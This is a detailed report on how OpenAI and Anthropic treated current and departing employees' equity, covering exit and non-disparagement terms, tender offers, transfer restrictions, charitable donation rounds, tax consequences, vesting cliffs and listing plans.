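Even an employee who is certain to win does worse by refusing. The table also leaves out the years of waiting, when the company would probably not invite the person to sell, and the risk that the units fall in value. A person whose family depends on the money would want much better odds than these averages imply. Refusing would make sense only if the employee valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI at six figures or more.

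By contrast, the company loses little by including a term that no court would uphold, unless a statute such as section 206.5 adds a penalty. Suppose 100 people leave OpenAI, 99 sign, and one refuses and wins in court. OpenAI has to let that person keep units they already owned and pay its own lawyers, but it still has 99 promises of silence.

Evidence on non-compete agreements suggests that people comply with contract terms even when courts would not enforce them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Those who had signed a non-compete were less likely to move to a competitor, including in states whose courts do not enforce such agreements. Many workers in those states gave the agreement as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer, especially those who thought a lawsuit was likely. The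 study shows an association and cannot fully rule out that employers who use non-competes attract people who would have stayed anyway. But most of these workers stood to lose far less than OpenAI's staff.

The survey also suggests that people's beliefs about enforcement matter more than the law. People leaving OpenAI had little chance to find out if their beliefs were wrong, because they faced a seven-day deadline, a secrecy clause and private arbitration.

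## Selling OpenAI stock after leaving

Until OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, former employees who keep their vested equity can sell it only in a tender offer that the company organises or in a private deal that it approves.

### What the July 2025 notice rules out

On July 16, 2025, OpenAI published a notice declaring that any transfer of its stock without the company's written consent is void. This blocks most of the ways a holder could raise money from the stock on their own.

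A former employee needs OpenAI's consent to sell their shares or borrow against them. If they sell without it, OpenAI will not recognise the buyer as the owner, and the buyer will want the money back. OpenAI warned that both buyer and seller may also be liable under securities law.

A forward contract is meant to get around OpenAI's transfer restrictions by delaying delivery of the shares. An investor pays, say, $800,000 now, and the employee promises to deliver the shares or their value after OpenAI goes public. OpenAI treats the contract as a breach even though no shares change hands when it is signed. It takes the same view of vehicles that hold the stock for outside investors, and of digital tokens that represent an interest in it.

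The penalty may be harsher than the word "void" suggests. If a sale is void, the seller should keep the shares. But OpenAI also warned that unauthorised deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity", which could leave the seller with nothing. It did not cite a contract term that gives it this power.

In May 2024 OpenAI promised, without conditions, not to cancel vested units. A year later it still claimed the power to cancel equity. It might see no conflict, because it would be punishing a breach of the transfer rules and not a refusal to sign or a critical remark, but the power had no exception for vested equity. No case of OpenAI using this power against a former employee has become public.

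OpenAI can also approve a private deal, though the notice set no standard for when it would. In one purchase, SoftBank bought about $240 million of stock from a small group of current and former staff, according to The Information. That brought employee sales since 2021 to nearly $3 billion by about early 2025. Most people have had to wait for a tender offer.

### The tender offers since 2021

According to CNBC, OpenAI told staff in 2024 that it would try to hold a tender offer about once a year, depending on company and market conditions. Its first tender offer took place in mid-2021 and its second in spring 2023. Since early 2024, the offers have been about ten months apart.

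| Sale | Price or valuation | Amount sold | Limit per person | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to March 2024 | $86 billion | Unknown | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff in at least two of the first three sales | Investors led by Thrive Capital |
| Late 2024 | $210 a share, $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | $10 million, with only $2 million assured to former staff | SoftBank |
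| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Unknown | OpenAI |

In February 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* reported that OpenAI had completed a deal for employees to sell shares at that valuation, after a delay from the previous year. OpenAI later extended the offer to people who had left, as Palazzolo and Victor reported in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*.

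*OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) described a plan to sell about $6 billion of stock in the October 2025 sale. OpenAI then authorised up to $10.3 billion, but people sold only about two-thirds of that, according to a CNBC report that appears in Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). A person briefed on internal discussions said the company saw the low take-up as a vote of confidence. Some of the largest holders had reached the cap and may have wanted to sell more.

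The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 600 people sold stock and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Those 75 people took about $2.25 billion, a third of the $6.6 billion total, and the others averaged at most about $8.3 million each. According to the Journal, OpenAI had tripled the cap from $10 million because investors asked for more stock. Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* attributes the increase to top researchers' frustration with the old limit, and both reasons could be true.

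Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026) values OpenAI at around $400 billion in the October 2025 sale, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025) and CNBC both give $500 billion.

The valuations also exaggerate what each holder gained. OpenAI's valuation rose 5.4-fold between the SoftBank sale and the August 2026 buyback. The share price rose only about 3.3-fold, from $210 to the $687.69 that Altman quoted to staff in June 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expects to go public within the next year the Information reports*. Most of the difference probably comes from new shares. (The comparison assumes that each unit became one share in the 2025 restructuring.)

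### When OpenAI is the buyer

In August 2026 OpenAI bought the stock itself and declined to comment on the deal, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. The company had raised $122 billion in March, so it could afford the $7 billion purchase.

OpenAI has an incentive to keep the price low when it buys the shares itself, because it pays any increase from its own funds. A higher price cost it nothing and helped its staff when SoftBank was the buyer. OpenAI also knows far more about its prospects than a former employee does. It used the valuation from the March funding round, which was defensible because outside investors had paid it, but by September it was asking new investors for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

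It is still unclear whether the August sellers got a poor price. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and that it had not yet completed the funding round. If investors pay that much, people who sold in August will have missed a gain of up to about 47%.

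### How OpenAI treated former staff before June 2024

In June 2024 CNBC obtained an internal document, "Overview and Recap of OpenAI's Tender Process", in which OpenAI sorted sellers into three groups. Current employees sold first, and former employees typically sold months later. In at least two offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each, while former employees could sell only $2 million.

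Former employees who had joined competitors were not in the tender offer and sold in separate transactions, either to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. The exit papers also made participation conditional on complying with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". Clause 7.9 of the 2023 agreement gave the company this discretion.

OpenAI said it dealt with former staff separately to avoid delays for current employees, and to find out how much stock current employees wanted to sell before it committed to terms for people who had left. It said it separated competitors' employees to keep confidential information from them. The law requires a company to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and OpenAI said it had previously disclosed detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft.

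The secrecy concern is legitimate, since a rival lab would learn a lot from those papers, and it explains why former staff at competitors sold separately. The concern about delay explains why other former staff sold later. Neither concern explains why a former employee could sell only a fifth as much as a current one. A shortage of buyers could justify some limit, but not a fixed one that applied regardless of demand. A simpler explanation is that higher limits for current staff gave them a reason to stay.

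Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private stock, told CNBC that companies have a lot of latitude over tender offers if the contract allows it. But he thought OpenAI was telling its staff that it would treat them as opponents once they left. A lawyer who asked not to be named saw a "plausible argument" for suing over how OpenAI treated former employees at competitors, because a financial penalty for joining a rival can work like a ban on competing.

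In late May 2024 a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers, and under what circumstances. He had not received an answer when CNBC published its report on June 11. A spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been offered the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". The company's earlier reply to Vox had mentioned only where people worked. But the new statement covered only past sales, and the word "eligible" left OpenAI free to decide who qualified.

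### The June 2024 changes

Less than two weeks after that report, OpenAI changed the rules in a document sent to holders through its equity software. In the document, which CNBC saw, the company promised the same sales limit to all current and former employees and advisers. Former staff working for competitors would join the same tender offers as other former staff.

The same document contained OpenAI's promise to stop enforcing forced redemptions at fair market value.

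OpenAI kept one preference for current staff. If people offer more stock than investors have agreed to buy, it fills orders from current staff first, and former staff sell less than they offered. The document, as CNBC described it, did not rule out excluding an individual from a sale, which the former employee had asked about in May. It also left open whether former staff could take part when OpenAI let people donate stock to charity.

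### Whether the promises held

The SoftBank sale in late 2024 was the first large test. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that everyone eligible could offer up to $10 million of stock and had until December 24 to decide. About $2 billion of stock qualified, but SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion. If people offered more than that, OpenAI would let current employees sell their full amount and assure former employees of only $2 million each.

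This followed the June policy, which had reserved the preference. But the amounts in an oversubscribed sale were the same as the old limits. The change was that a former employee with enough stock could now sell at least $2 million, which had previously been the maximum. Later reports put the sale at $1.5 billion, too close to SoftBank's ceiling to show whether OpenAI reduced the amount anyone could sell.

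The same sale was relevant to the promise about competitors. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, seemed to meet the conditions. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees took part, so outsiders do not know whether a rival's staff sold.

Former employees were among those who sold OpenAI stock in October 2025, and reports mention only one cap, of $30 million. Sellers offered far less stock than OpenAI had authorised for sale, so it probably had no reason to limit how much former staff sold. Former staff could sell again in August 2026. No forced repurchase has become public since June 2024.

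The sales so far are therefore consistent with the promises, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI has not published how much former employees sold in any of them, and the totals are too large to show whether a single critic was excluded.

It is unclear whether the promises bind OpenAI. The company said in 2024 that it would revise its documents, but no revised version is public. It then replaced the units with ordinary stock in a restructuring reported on October 28, 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The October tender offer had closed almost four weeks earlier, so the August 2026 buyback is the only large sale under the new structure. Unless the new stock's terms contain the promises, OpenAI can change its equal access policy.

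A former employee who lost access to OpenAI's share sales could try to enforce the policy in court. Courts sometimes hold a company to a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract. But OpenAI has never promised to hold any particular sale, so it could avoid this claim by not holding sales at all.

### What a missed sale costs

The employee in the earlier examples left after 30 months with 2,500 vested units. Suppose that person joined in May 2022 and left in November 2024, just before the SoftBank deadline.

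They first have to meet the two-year rule. Goldman reported that people must have received their equity more than two years earlier, while CNBC wrote that they must have "held" it that long. The two years almost certainly run from the grant rather than from vesting, so all 2,500 units qualify. Business Today reported that many people who joined after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 could sell in October 2025. With a one-year cliff, their first units vested in November 2023 at the earliest, so a two-year test that ran from vesting would have excluded them until at least November 2025. Under that test, this employee could sell nothing in 2024, because their first units vested in May 2023.

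At $210 each, the units are worth $525,000, well below any cap. If the employee misses the deadline, the next sale is in October 2025, when the units are worth about $1,075,000 at the reported price of about $430. At $687.69 in August 2026, they are worth about $1,719,000. In hindsight, an employee who missed both earlier sales would have more than three times as much as one who sold at $210.

Nobody knew that in December 2024. If the price had instead halved, the units would have been worth $262,500 at the next sale. An employee who needed $200,000 for a house in January 2025 could not have sold shares, borrowed against them or signed a forward contract. For someone with few other savings, the ten-month wait could matter more than the price.

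### What a cap costs

A cap matters to people with larger holdings. Take two people who each have 50,000 units, worth $10.5 million in the SoftBank sale. One still works at OpenAI and sells the full $10 million. The other has left, and because the sale is oversubscribed, can sell only $2 million. The table shows what each has at the next sale, counting cash and remaining units, before tax:

| Price at the next sale | Current employee | Former employee |
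|---|---|---|
| $105 | $10.25 million | $6.25 million |
| $210 | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |
| $430 | $11.0 million | $19.4 million |

At $430, roughly the actual price, the cutback made the former employee $8.4 million richer. But it also left about 80% of their holding tied to a company they no longer worked for. They could not reduce that risk, whereas the current employee chose how much to take.

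The former employee also needed an invitation to the next sale. Someone with $8.5 million still in OpenAI stock has a strong reason not to annoy the people who decide who can sell, even if they have never excluded anyone.

### How tax narrows the choice

The tax depends on the kind of equity. Holders of the old units usually owed capital gains tax, and only on what they sold, so the sale provided the cash to pay it. If the employee with 2,500 units had paid nothing for them and sold them all at $210, they would owe $183,750 at a combined rate of 35% and keep $341,250.

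Restricted stock units can be harder to manage, because their value may count as ordinary income as soon as the holder gets the chance to sell. Suppose a former employee has $10.5 million of them, all taxable when a sale opens, at a combined rate of 50%. They owe $5.25 million. If a cutback limits them to selling $2 million, they are $3.25 million short, and they cannot borrow against the remaining stock. Selling nothing would increase the shortfall, because the tax would be due anyway.

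Companies often prevent staff from owing tax on shares they can't sell, either by keeping back enough shares to pay the tax or by arranging for shares to be taxed only once people can sell them. The terms that determine whether OpenAI does either are not public. A former employee would want to know whether it does before deciding how much to sell.

### When OpenAI might list

A public listing would let former staff sell without an invitation. In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had filed a confidential prospectus. It said it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

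Altman told staff that he expected OpenAI to list within the next year, but that it might do better to delay if AI systems became able to create new AI on their own. Later that month, The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. Its advisers were worried about volatile markets and the weak performance of SpaceX's shares after its listing, and Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion.

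Observers saw the August buyback as further evidence of a delay in listing, according to Walter (2026) in *OpenAI-Aktie*. A company about to list has less need to arrange a private sale. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would probably be ready to go public in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). By December 1, EconoTimes was reporting a target of the first half of 2027.

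If OpenAI listed on June 30, 2027, with a traditional 180-day lock-up, former staff could not sell freely until December 27. If OpenAI kept to its recent pattern of a tender offer every ten months, the next would fall around June 2027, but it may not hold one if it is about to list. Without one, someone who missed the August 2026 sale would wait about sixteen months for their next chance to sell.

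## Donating OpenAI stock

Former employees need OpenAI's consent to donate their stock to a charity, just as they do to sell it, because a gift of stock is a transfer. OpenAI has mostly given that consent in donation rounds, when it lets people donate a limited amount of their vested equity. It held rounds in 2021 and 2022, then none until November 2025.

### Why people give stock instead of cash

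People who own stock that has risen a lot can give more by donating it directly than by selling it first. A California resident who sells $1 million of stock that cost almost nothing pays, at the top rates, 20% in federal capital gains tax, 3.8% in federal tax on investment income, and 13.3% to the state. That comes to $371,000 and leaves $629,000 to give. If the owner donates the stock instead, nobody pays tax on the gain, because charities are generally exempt when they sell.

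The owner can also deduct the full market value of the donated stock, including the gain they never paid tax on, from their taxable income.

| | Sell, then give cash | Give the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the gain | $371,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $629,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Donor can deduct | $629,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Federal tax the deduction saves, at 35% | $220,000 | $350,000 |

(The last row assumes a donor with enough salary in the top federal bracket, where a deduction has saved at most 35% since January 2026. Against capital gains it saves less.)

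Donating the stock leaves the charity $371,000 and the donor about $130,000 better off, and governments collect about $500,000 less. In UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, the scholar Ellen Aprill calls this a double benefit. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to donate large amounts of stock after their companies go public, and some members of Congress object to the lost revenue.

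OpenAI's early staff fit the example closely because they paid nothing for their units and declared them to the IRS as worth $0, so nearly the whole sale price would be taxable gain. Staff with the newer restricted stock units save less tax by donating, because they may owe income tax on the shares' value whether they sell the shares or give them away. In that case, donating the shares saves tax only on any later rise in their value.

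### The conditions on the deduction

If a donor has owned the stock for a year or less, the deduction is generally limited to what they paid for it, which for early OpenAI staff is close to nothing. The same limit applies to private stock given to most private foundations, including one the donor set up.

Many donors use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that takes the gift now and pays it out to charities later. The organisation that runs the fund counts as a public charity, so the donor can deduct the full value of the stock. But the organisation can refuse stock that it may not be able to sell for years.

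Donors can deduct gifts of stock only up to 30% of their income each year, and they can carry the rest forward for five more years. Someone who earns $600,000 and gives $1 million of stock can deduct $180,000 a year, so using up the deduction takes six years. Someone who earns $300,000 and makes the same gift can deduct only $540,000 over those six years and loses the deduction for the other $460,000.

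Private stock has no market price, so the donor needs a qualified appraisal for gifts above $10,000. *The Business of Giving* (2023), a set of slides from the Lowell Milken Institute at UCLA's law school, says the IRS and the courts enforce this rule strictly. They may deny the whole deduction over a technical mistake, even if the stock was worth more than the donor claimed, and the donor is responsible for getting the appraisal right.

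The slides also describe a tax risk in donating stock shortly before a sale. If the sale is practically certain when the gift is made, the IRS can treat the donor as having sold the stock and given away the cash, so the donor still owes the tax. An OpenAI employee who had already committed units to a tender offer could not safely have donated them the week before the money arrived. Holding a donation round some time after a tender offer avoids most of this risk, and OpenAI planned its rounds in that order in both 2024 and 2025.

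### How OpenAI's units made giving harder

A holder of listed shares can transfer them to a charity in a few days, and the charity can then sell them. OpenAI's units were interests in a private partnership, and a charity that received them would have faced the same limits on selling as a former employee. As a partner, the charity might also have owed tax on its share of any business profits, which charities normally avoid by holding shares instead. For these reasons, some charities would have declined the gift.

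Getting an appraisal was also difficult because former employees could not see the company's books. An appraiser would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI chose to provide, or on prices from recent share sales, which helped but could be many months old.

### The round that did not happen

When OpenAI let staff sell units in early 2024, it told them to expect a chance to donate soon afterwards, but it then put the donation round on hold indefinitely, according to Field's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (The Verge, November 2025).

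HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) instead links the promise to the SoftBank sale, a mistake The Verge had also made and corrected. The dates support the correction, because a round 18 months late in November 2025 would have been due around May 2024, seven months before SoftBank's deadline.

The dispute over exit papers also took place in May 2024. Nothing links the two events, but just afterwards OpenAI told staff that it expected to offer future donation rounds "to active employees only" and did not guarantee any, according to messages that CNBC saw that June. Anyone who planned to donate a large part of their units therefore had a reason not to resign.

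In 2025, staff complained about the delay on Slack and at company meetings. A source told Field that OpenAI had used the prospect of donating stock to attract recruits, which made the delay more troubling. Anthropic was offering to match its employees' donations, so candidates could compare the two companies' offers.

### OpenAI's reasons

According to AllMind AI's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, OpenAI said it had to control its cap table, the list of who owns a company's equity, because of its unusual structure as a business under a nonprofit parent. This source is an automated summary of a 2025 news report and deserves less weight than Field's reporting. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was among the managers who told staff that funding rounds and the restructuring came first.

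A private company has to watch how many shareholders it has, so it has some reason to worry about who receives donated stock. In a tender offer it picks a few investors, but in a donation round each employee may pick a different charity. That concern could justify a short list of approved recipients. Two or three donor-advised funds could have held everyone's gifts, adding no more owners than an ordinary share sale. According to AllMind AI, OpenAI also made at least one exception in 2023, a year without a donation round, so it could approve a gift when it wanted to.

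The restructuring is a better explanation. OpenAI was about to replace the units with ordinary stock, and until it settled the terms, neither a charity nor an appraiser could be sure what a unit would become. The timing also fits, since reports of the new window appeared less than three weeks after the company announced that the change was complete. But the restructuring explains the delay in 2025 better than the one in the spring of 2024, when OpenAI had not yet announced any plan to restructure. OpenAI also still ran two large sales of the same units during the hold.

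AllMind AI's summary mentions another possible motive, that OpenAI did not want certain AI safety nonprofits among its owners, but does not attribute this concern to the company. A nonprofit could have done little with a former employee's old units, which carried no vote and almost no access to information. The concern is more reasonable for the new stock, because ordinary stockholders in a Delaware company can usually ask to inspect some of its records. But OpenAI reopened donations only after it had moved to ordinary stock, which counts against the theory.

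### The November 2025 window

OpenAI's equity team emailed current and former staff to say that anyone with eligible shares could donate them. The 2024 messages had not led people to expect that former staff would be included.

Field reports that the deadline gave people well under the 20 business days that federal rules require for a tender offer, but does not give the exact length. Those rules did not apply because nobody was buying the stock. OpenAI strongly recommended consulting a tax or financial adviser, which some people found hard to do in the time they had. They did not need an appraisal by the deadline, since a donor has until the due date of their tax return to get one.

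A source told Field that the shares had a fair market value of about $483 each, 12% above the October tender offer price of about $430. The source thought part of the increase came from the restructuring, which reduced the future profits that OpenAI might owe its nonprofit.

Some people had fewer units left to donate because they had so little notice. Suppose an employee had decided to give away $1 million of units but sold them in October because donations were on hold. After tax at the top rates, $629,000 would have been left for the charity. The same units would have been worth about $1,123,000 if donated in November. If OpenAI had told staff in September that a donation round was coming, the charity would have received nearly $500,000 more.

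The timing was good, however, for people who had sold other stock in October, because the sale raised their 2025 income and so increased the amount of donated stock they could deduct that year. An employee who sold the maximum of $30 million could deduct up to about $9 million of stock given before the end of December. The Currency reported that some of the roughly 75 people who sold the maximum put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds. Since the cap kept them from selling those shares, they gave up less by donating them than the market value suggests.

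OpenAI does not appear to have published a total for the round, and it is unclear whether it held another in 2026. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* describes the sellers in the August 2026 buyback as current and former employees, which leaves open whether charities holding donated shares could also sell. If they could not, much of what people gave in 2025 may still be in OpenAI stock and not yet available to spend.

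### What the delay cost donors and charities

Suppose an employee promised a small charity $1 million of units in the spring of 2024, expecting the donation round to open within weeks. When OpenAI put the round on hold, the employee could wait or pay in cash. Paying $1 million in cash would have required selling about $1.59 million of units at the next tender offer, if they were eligible to sell that much, because tax at the top rates would take the rest. They would have recovered part of the tax later through the charitable deduction.

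Waiting also had a tax cost for some donors. Unused deductions carry forward but not back, so a gift in 2025 could not reduce the tax on a sale in early 2024. Someone who made $3.4 million from such a sale could have deducted a $1 million gift of stock in full the same year. If they gave the stock in November 2025 instead, with only a $600,000 salary, they would need until 2030 to use the full deduction. Federal deductions for top earners also became slightly less valuable in January 2026, and Congress could reduce their value further before OpenAI goes public.

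A charity loses more from uncertainty than from delay. It can plan around money that will arrive in eighteen months, but it can't responsibly hire someone for a two-year project when the gift paying for it may come next month or never. OpenAI gave staff no date, so donors couldn't tell charities when to expect the money.

The rise in OpenAI's price had the opposite effect. Units worth $1 million at SoftBank's price in December 2024 were worth $2.3 million the following November, at $483 a unit. Donors who kept their units could give far more than they had planned, and some charities may have gained overall. But nobody could have counted on the rise, and a larger gift a year later would not have helped a charity that had to close a programme in 2024.

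### Whether it affected groups that scrutinise the labs

OpenAI employed many people who worried about the dangers of AI, and several of its best-known former employees resigned partly over safety. Some of these people would probably donate to organisations that study AI risks or argue for regulation. These groups are often small, so one gift from an early employee could cover a year's budget. If OpenAI's delay held back such gifts, the company reduced its critics' funding, whether or not it meant to.

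This argument is reasonable but has little direct evidence. AllMind AI's summary mentions a possible concern about safety nonprofits, which suggests that people expected some of the gifts to go to them. No group appears to have said publicly that it lost or waited for a gift because of the hold, and no list of intended recipients is public. Donors could have sold units in the SoftBank sale and given cash, so the hold probably reduced and delayed this funding without stopping it.

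The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics in litigation connected with its restructuring, and that this had unsettled leaders in the sector. The subpoenas make a hostile motive for the hold on donations more plausible, but the delay could still be purely administrative.

Even a large effect would be hard to see from outside. Donor-advised funds do not have to disclose which donor recommended which grant, and they can hold money for years before paying it out. A safety group that received a grant in 2026 might not know that the money came from OpenAI stock, or that the donor had meant to give it two years earlier.

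## Anthropic's vesting, donation and lock-up terms

Anthropic also paid its staff in private stock until it listed in November 2026, and it asked some people who left to promise not to criticise it. But it offered cash for the promise, and it says it never put anyone's vested stock at risk.

### Non-disparagement terms in severance agreements

Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements came to light in the summer of 2024, a few weeks after Vox published OpenAI's exit papers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had asked employees to sign the agreements and never to mention them. Neel Nanda, the safety researcher who had called OpenAI's terms outrageous, confirmed that he had signed one. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he wrote that he had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and received a cash payment. He had no equity that the company could threaten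 to take back. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and should have thought harder about declining.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company in posts collected on LessWrong as *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, so nobody had risked vested stock by criticising the company. He said it had, however, included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on Twitter that McCandlish had given the company's official position.

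June 1 was two weeks after Piper's first report on OpenAI, so the dispute there probably prompted the review. One commenter asked why Anthropic had not disclosed its own agreements then, instead of waiting until Habryka raised them.

McCandlish promised people who had already signed that they were free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also wrote that the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka called this a lie, because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade signers from doing so, and Nanda said his own had been explicit. McCandlish then replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, only that everyone could now talk about theirs. Nanda's account is first-hand, so "unclear" was wrong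 for at least one agreement, though Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

Anthropic promised its former staff less than OpenAI had on non-disparagement. OpenAI released former staff from these clauses unless they were mutual, while Anthropic's general commitment covered only safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise how Anthropic treated its customers would have needed an individual release. Nanda asked for one, and Anthropic released him from both the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. McCandlish invited others to contact HR. He also said that Anthropic would keep honouring mutual agreements, so some former staff may still be bound.

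Employees had much less to lose than at OpenAI, though. According to McCandlish, those who refused to sign lost only their severance and kept all their vested stock. Anthropic's agreements were also probably easier to enforce, because the company gave something new in return for the promise.

Some participants in the discussion thought the terms were ordinary. One had received two severance templates for a start-up, from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause. Anthropic may well have copied its terms from such a template. That would make bad intent less likely, but the secrecy clause still kept outsiders from knowing which former employees were free to speak.

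### Jacob Coxon and the six-month cliff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and he told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that employees had to stay six months before any stock vested. He left with none. (Nanda also left without equity, after six months in 2022, so the cliff may have been longer then.)

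He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He accused both companies of concentrating on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight.

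Axios described Coxon as having given up his equity, but he had not yet earned any. Anthropic took nothing from him that was his, and he knew the cost before he resigned. It can still have been a large sum. Suppose someone joined when he did with a grant of 16,000 shares, vesting evenly over four years after a six-month cliff. In two more months they would have vested

16,000 × 6/48 = 2,000 shares,

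worth $166,000 at the $83 a share that Anthropic charged investors when it listed. The shares would have vested around early November, shortly before trading began. (The grant and the four-year schedule are assumptions, since the size of Coxon's grant is not public.)

After Coxon resigned, Anthropic had nothing of his to withhold, whereas OpenAI had been able to use departing employees' vested units to bargain with them. Anthropic could have obtained a promise from him only by offering something new.

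He criticised OpenAI even though he still held equity in it and could sell that stock only with its consent, because the company was private.

OpenAI no longer had a cliff by then. On a grant of 4,000 units with monthly vesting, a new employee who left OpenAI after the same four months would keep 333 units, compared with none at Anthropic.

Anthropic's six-month cliff is half the traditional length. But under any cliff, an employee who leaves early because of doubts about a lab's safety gives up equity, and one who resigns a week before the cliff date loses the most.

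### What a leaver keeps

Former Anthropic employees have been able to keep and sell their vested stock. The company invited both former and current staff to a 2025 buyback and grouped them together in its rules for selling stock after the listing. Neither step would make sense if people normally lost vested stock by leaving.

McCandlish's statement about non-disparagement ruled out taking back vested stock over criticism of the company. A stock plan can allow recovery for other reasons, such as misconduct or going to work for a competitor. Whether Anthropic could recover stock for such reasons depends on its stock plans and each person's award agreement.

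Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco, so a dispute over its stock would raise the same conflict between Delaware and California law as a dispute over OpenAI's units. The promise not to punish critics would help a former employee under either state's law, because one co-founder made it, another confirmed it, and people may have relied on it when they decided to speak.

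Since the listing, Anthropic has also had to follow Rule 10D-1 on recovering executives' pay, but the rule does not apply to ordinary researchers, current or former.

### Sales before the listing

Until November 2026, Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, depended on company-organised share sales. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that current and former staff with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares in the 2025 buyback, to a maximum of $2 million each. Anthropic bought the shares at the price set in its March funding round, which valued the company at $61.5 billion.

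The $2 million cap was the same for both groups, a principle that OpenAI had adopted only in June 2024.

Anthropic's two-year condition could be harder on leavers than the one OpenAI used in the SoftBank sale. OpenAI required the equity to be two years old, so someone who left after 20 months could sell once their grant reached that age. Anthropic, as The Decoder described it, required two years of employment. If so, someone who left after 20 months could never meet the condition, however long they held the stock.

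With hindsight, the 20% limit made people richer. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors, gives a price of $5.61 a share for early 2025, adjusted for a share split in September 2026. A former employee with 100,000 shares on the adjusted count could have sold 20,000 of them for $112,200. The 80,000 they had to keep were worth $6.64 million at the listing price. But the limit also stopped anyone from selling half their stock in 2025 to buy a house or to stop depending on one company.

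Anthropic also reportedly organised a tender offer in the spring of 2026. If it used the $25.91 price from the funding round at the start of that year, sellers received less than a third of what new shareholders paid in November.

### The donation match

Anthropic has also offered to match the stock its employees give to charity. Reportedly, the match is one for one on up to 25% of a person's grant and was more generous for people who joined earlier.

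On these terms, an employee with a grant of 16,000 shares could have up to 4,000 matched. If they gave 4,000 shares worth $83 each, the charity would receive 8,000, worth $664,000. The donor would still get the tax advantages of giving stock instead of cash. If they gave 6,000, Anthropic would match only the first 4,000, and the charity would receive 10,000.

Anthropic's accounts show that it makes non-cash charitable contributions, but not how much they are worth. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion. The adjusted figure excludes these contributions and stock pay. Together they must account for most of the $3 billion difference, but the donation match is only one possible part of it.

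A match of this size can affect when people leave. If Anthropic matched gifts only from current staff, someone planning to donate 4,000 shares would double the gift by making it before resigning. OpenAI's 2024 plan to limit donation rounds to current employees gave its staff a similar reason to stay. Someone in Coxon's position, with no vested stock to give, would not benefit from a match.

### Votes for current employees

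In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it planned to issue Class E shares to all employees except its seven co-founders after the offering. These shares carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so they give holders no claim on profits and nothing valuable to sell.

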